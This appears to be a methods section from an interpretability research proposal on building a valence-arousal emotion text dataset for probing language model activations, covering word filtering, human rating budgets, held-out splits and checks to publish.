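Telling a model not to name the emotion doesn't reliably prevent it from doing so. In a corpus that Barenholtz analysed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote neutral dialogues and, with this instruction, stories about 12 emotions on 100 topics. The corpus's creator discarded 493 of the 1,300 texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. This left between 41 and 91 stories per emotion instead of 100, so the filter also made the dataset uneven. A stronger model may follow the instruction better.

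The remaining words also carry a lot of information about a story's emotion. Barenholtz represented each story as an average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order and context. On held-out topics, these averages identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest can contain many words that often occur near "desperate" without using the word itself.

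Keeman gave each emotional text a neutral twin with the same people, objects and setting. In one emotional text, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its twin, the fund has grown by 4%. A check against word lists found no emotion words, but the twins still differ in ordinary words such as "zero" and "withdrawal". An automatic classifier put only 5.2% of the emotional texts in the intended category, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. The classifier may depend on those words, or the texts may not convey the intended emotions clearly. Readers' ratings could distinguish between these explanations.

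Keeman also included 48 vivid texts without emotional content, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. The neutral cells need texts like these because otherwise a probe could learn to detect vivid description instead of arousal.

The design therefore filters out emotion words and their variants, then fits the same probe to averaged word vectors as a baseline. Only the accuracy that the model's activations add is evidence for more than vocabulary. A small extra set could keep the words almost constant. Sofroniew and colleagues used sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number between safe and dangerous doses. A few dozen such templates would test whether the arousal probe responds to what the text means.

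### Rating and relabelling the texts

Prompting for a certain valence and arousal doesn't guarantee that the text will have them. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, gave Llama 3.1 8B numerical targets and scored its answers with a separate model. The scores correlated with the targets at 0.80 for valence but only 0.46 for arousal, perhaps partly because the scoring model was less accurate on arousal. The average distance from the target was 0.138, about half the width of a cell. An error this small with a correlation this weak implies that the arousal targets were close together, so we can learn little from this result about the edges of the plane.

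Kim then trained the model to prefer answers that scored closer to the target, which raised the correlations to 0.93 and 0.75. However, another model rated these answers less relevant to their prompts (3.11 out of 5, down from 3.68). This drop in relevance could weaken control over topic in a crossed dataset.

Checking a small sample isn't enough to confirm the labels. Sofroniew and colleagues read 300 of their 205,200 stories, ten for each of 30 emotions. A check of this size could reveal a general failure, but not which of the unread stories failed to convey their intended emotion.

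Automatic labels are cheaper than labels from human readers but share the weaknesses of the models that produce them. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), three recent models rated the distress in 705 turns from counselling conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. The models could agree this closely while making the same mistakes about human readers. An emotion classifier used in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had a reported accuracy of only 66% on six emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models are also poor at reproducing disagreement between readers, and that all raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the GoEmotions comments.

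Ten people therefore rate every text without knowing its intended cell. They rate the main character's feelings rather than their own, because a reader may feel calm about a character's panic. The researcher moves each text to the cell where its average ratings fall, then commissions new texts wherever a topic has fewer than five in a cell and sets aside the extras wherever it has too many. Moving texts between cells puts some templates in one cell twice and leaves them out of another, so the final dataset should record each text's template.

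If people disagree about a character's arousal as much as Warriner and colleagues' raters did about single words, the average of ten ratings has an error of about 0.18, so even a text exactly in the middle of an arousal band would be sorted into that band only about half the time. Some texts will also reach an outer cell only because a few people gave extreme ratings, so the ratings used for sorting exaggerate how extreme the outer cells are. Collecting two new ratings for every text after sorting avoids this bias and gives 80 new ratings per cell, enough to estimate the cell's average arousal to within about 0.06.

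The full budget, including the texts that fail, is more than 18,000 ratings. The table assumes that the word filter removes 38% of the drafts, as in the corpus Barenholtz analysed, and that a quarter of the rated texts are extras.

| Stage | Texts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 3,900 | None |
| Texts that pass the word filter | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Texts kept in the grid | 1,800 | 18,000 of the 24,000 |
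| Fresh ratings after sorting | The same 1,800 | 3,600 more |

The fresh averages replace each cell's nominal centre with a measured position. The researcher uses these positions to compute the conceptual distance between all 990 pairs of cells, with a metric chosen before looking at any activations. To estimate the uncertainty of each distance, the researcher draws readers and texts at random with replacement, recomputes all the distances and repeats this about 1,000 times. Distances between neighbouring cells will be the least certain relative to their size. The dataset should include the distances, their uncertainties and every individual rating, so that others can try a different metric.

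### Three ways to hold out texts

The design uses three splits, each with a harder test than the one before.

| Split | Texts held out | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| By text | One template from each topic in all its versions, about 360 texts | The probe has not just memorised individual texts |
| By topic | One topic at a time, 225 texts | The probe works on a topic it was not fitted to |
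| By region | One quadrant of the plane at a time, 400 to 480 texts | The relation extends to emotions it was not fitted to |

The held-out templates in the split by text should include some from each of the three sources. Success on this split is still a weak result, because the probe was trained on other texts from the same cells and topics.

A probe that succeeds on the split by topic may still rely on shared vocabulary, since Barenholtz's word vectors also worked on new topics. The researcher should therefore run the word-vector baseline on every split and compare the errors.

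The split by region is much harder. Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on places with Llama-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B and several kinds of word vector. With an ordinary split, R² was between 0.48 and 0.89. When he held out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. When he predicted the years in which historical figures died, holding out whole periods reduced R² to 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, and made it negative for the word vectors.

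For this dataset, the most relevant quadrant to hold out is the calm, pleasant one, with 11 cells and 440 texts. If a probe fitted to the other three quadrants predicts its ratings well, the model represents these emotions along much the same valence and arousal directions as the rest. If the probe predicts them poorly, the representation may curve, or the probe may extrapolate badly. Holding out a block of four interior cells helps to distinguish these cases, because the probe then has training data on every side. If the probe succeeds there but fails on the quadrant, the dataset probably contains enough information about the plane, but a linear probe can't extrapolate beyond the edge of its training data.

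### Checks to publish

A map of counts should show the number of texts in each cell, broken down by topic, template and writer. It should mark the 19 empty cells and give the reason for each.

The fill distance depends on the region, so the region should be stated. Measured from the cell centres, the fill distance is 0.18 over the 45 filled cells, 0.40 over Russell's disc and 0.53 over the whole square. Once the ratings have been collected, the researcher should recompute all three values from the measured positions.

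Valence and arousal should have almost no correlation with text length. If length is unrelated to them, the correlations measured over 1,800 texts would usually fall between −0.05 and 0.05. The researcher should also check whether length correlates with distance from neutral, because an ordinary correlation could miss texts getting longer towards both ends of a scale. For topic, the researcher should measure the share of the variation in valence and arousal that it explains. Valence and arousal have a correlation of only −0.04 with each other over the 45 cell centres, and the correlation between the measured ratings should be close to that.

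The researcher should report the size and direction of the probe's error separately for each cell. Rotating which templates are held out gives each of the 40 texts in a cell a prediction from a probe that was not fitted to that text.

Finally, the researcher repeats the main analysis, leaving out one topic, one writer or one region of the plane at a time. Dropping the 11 calm, pleasant cells is particularly useful because GoEmotions has a similar gap. If the full dataset gives a disc and the reduced one gives a V with the same model, layer and method, then missing emotions alone can change the reported shape.
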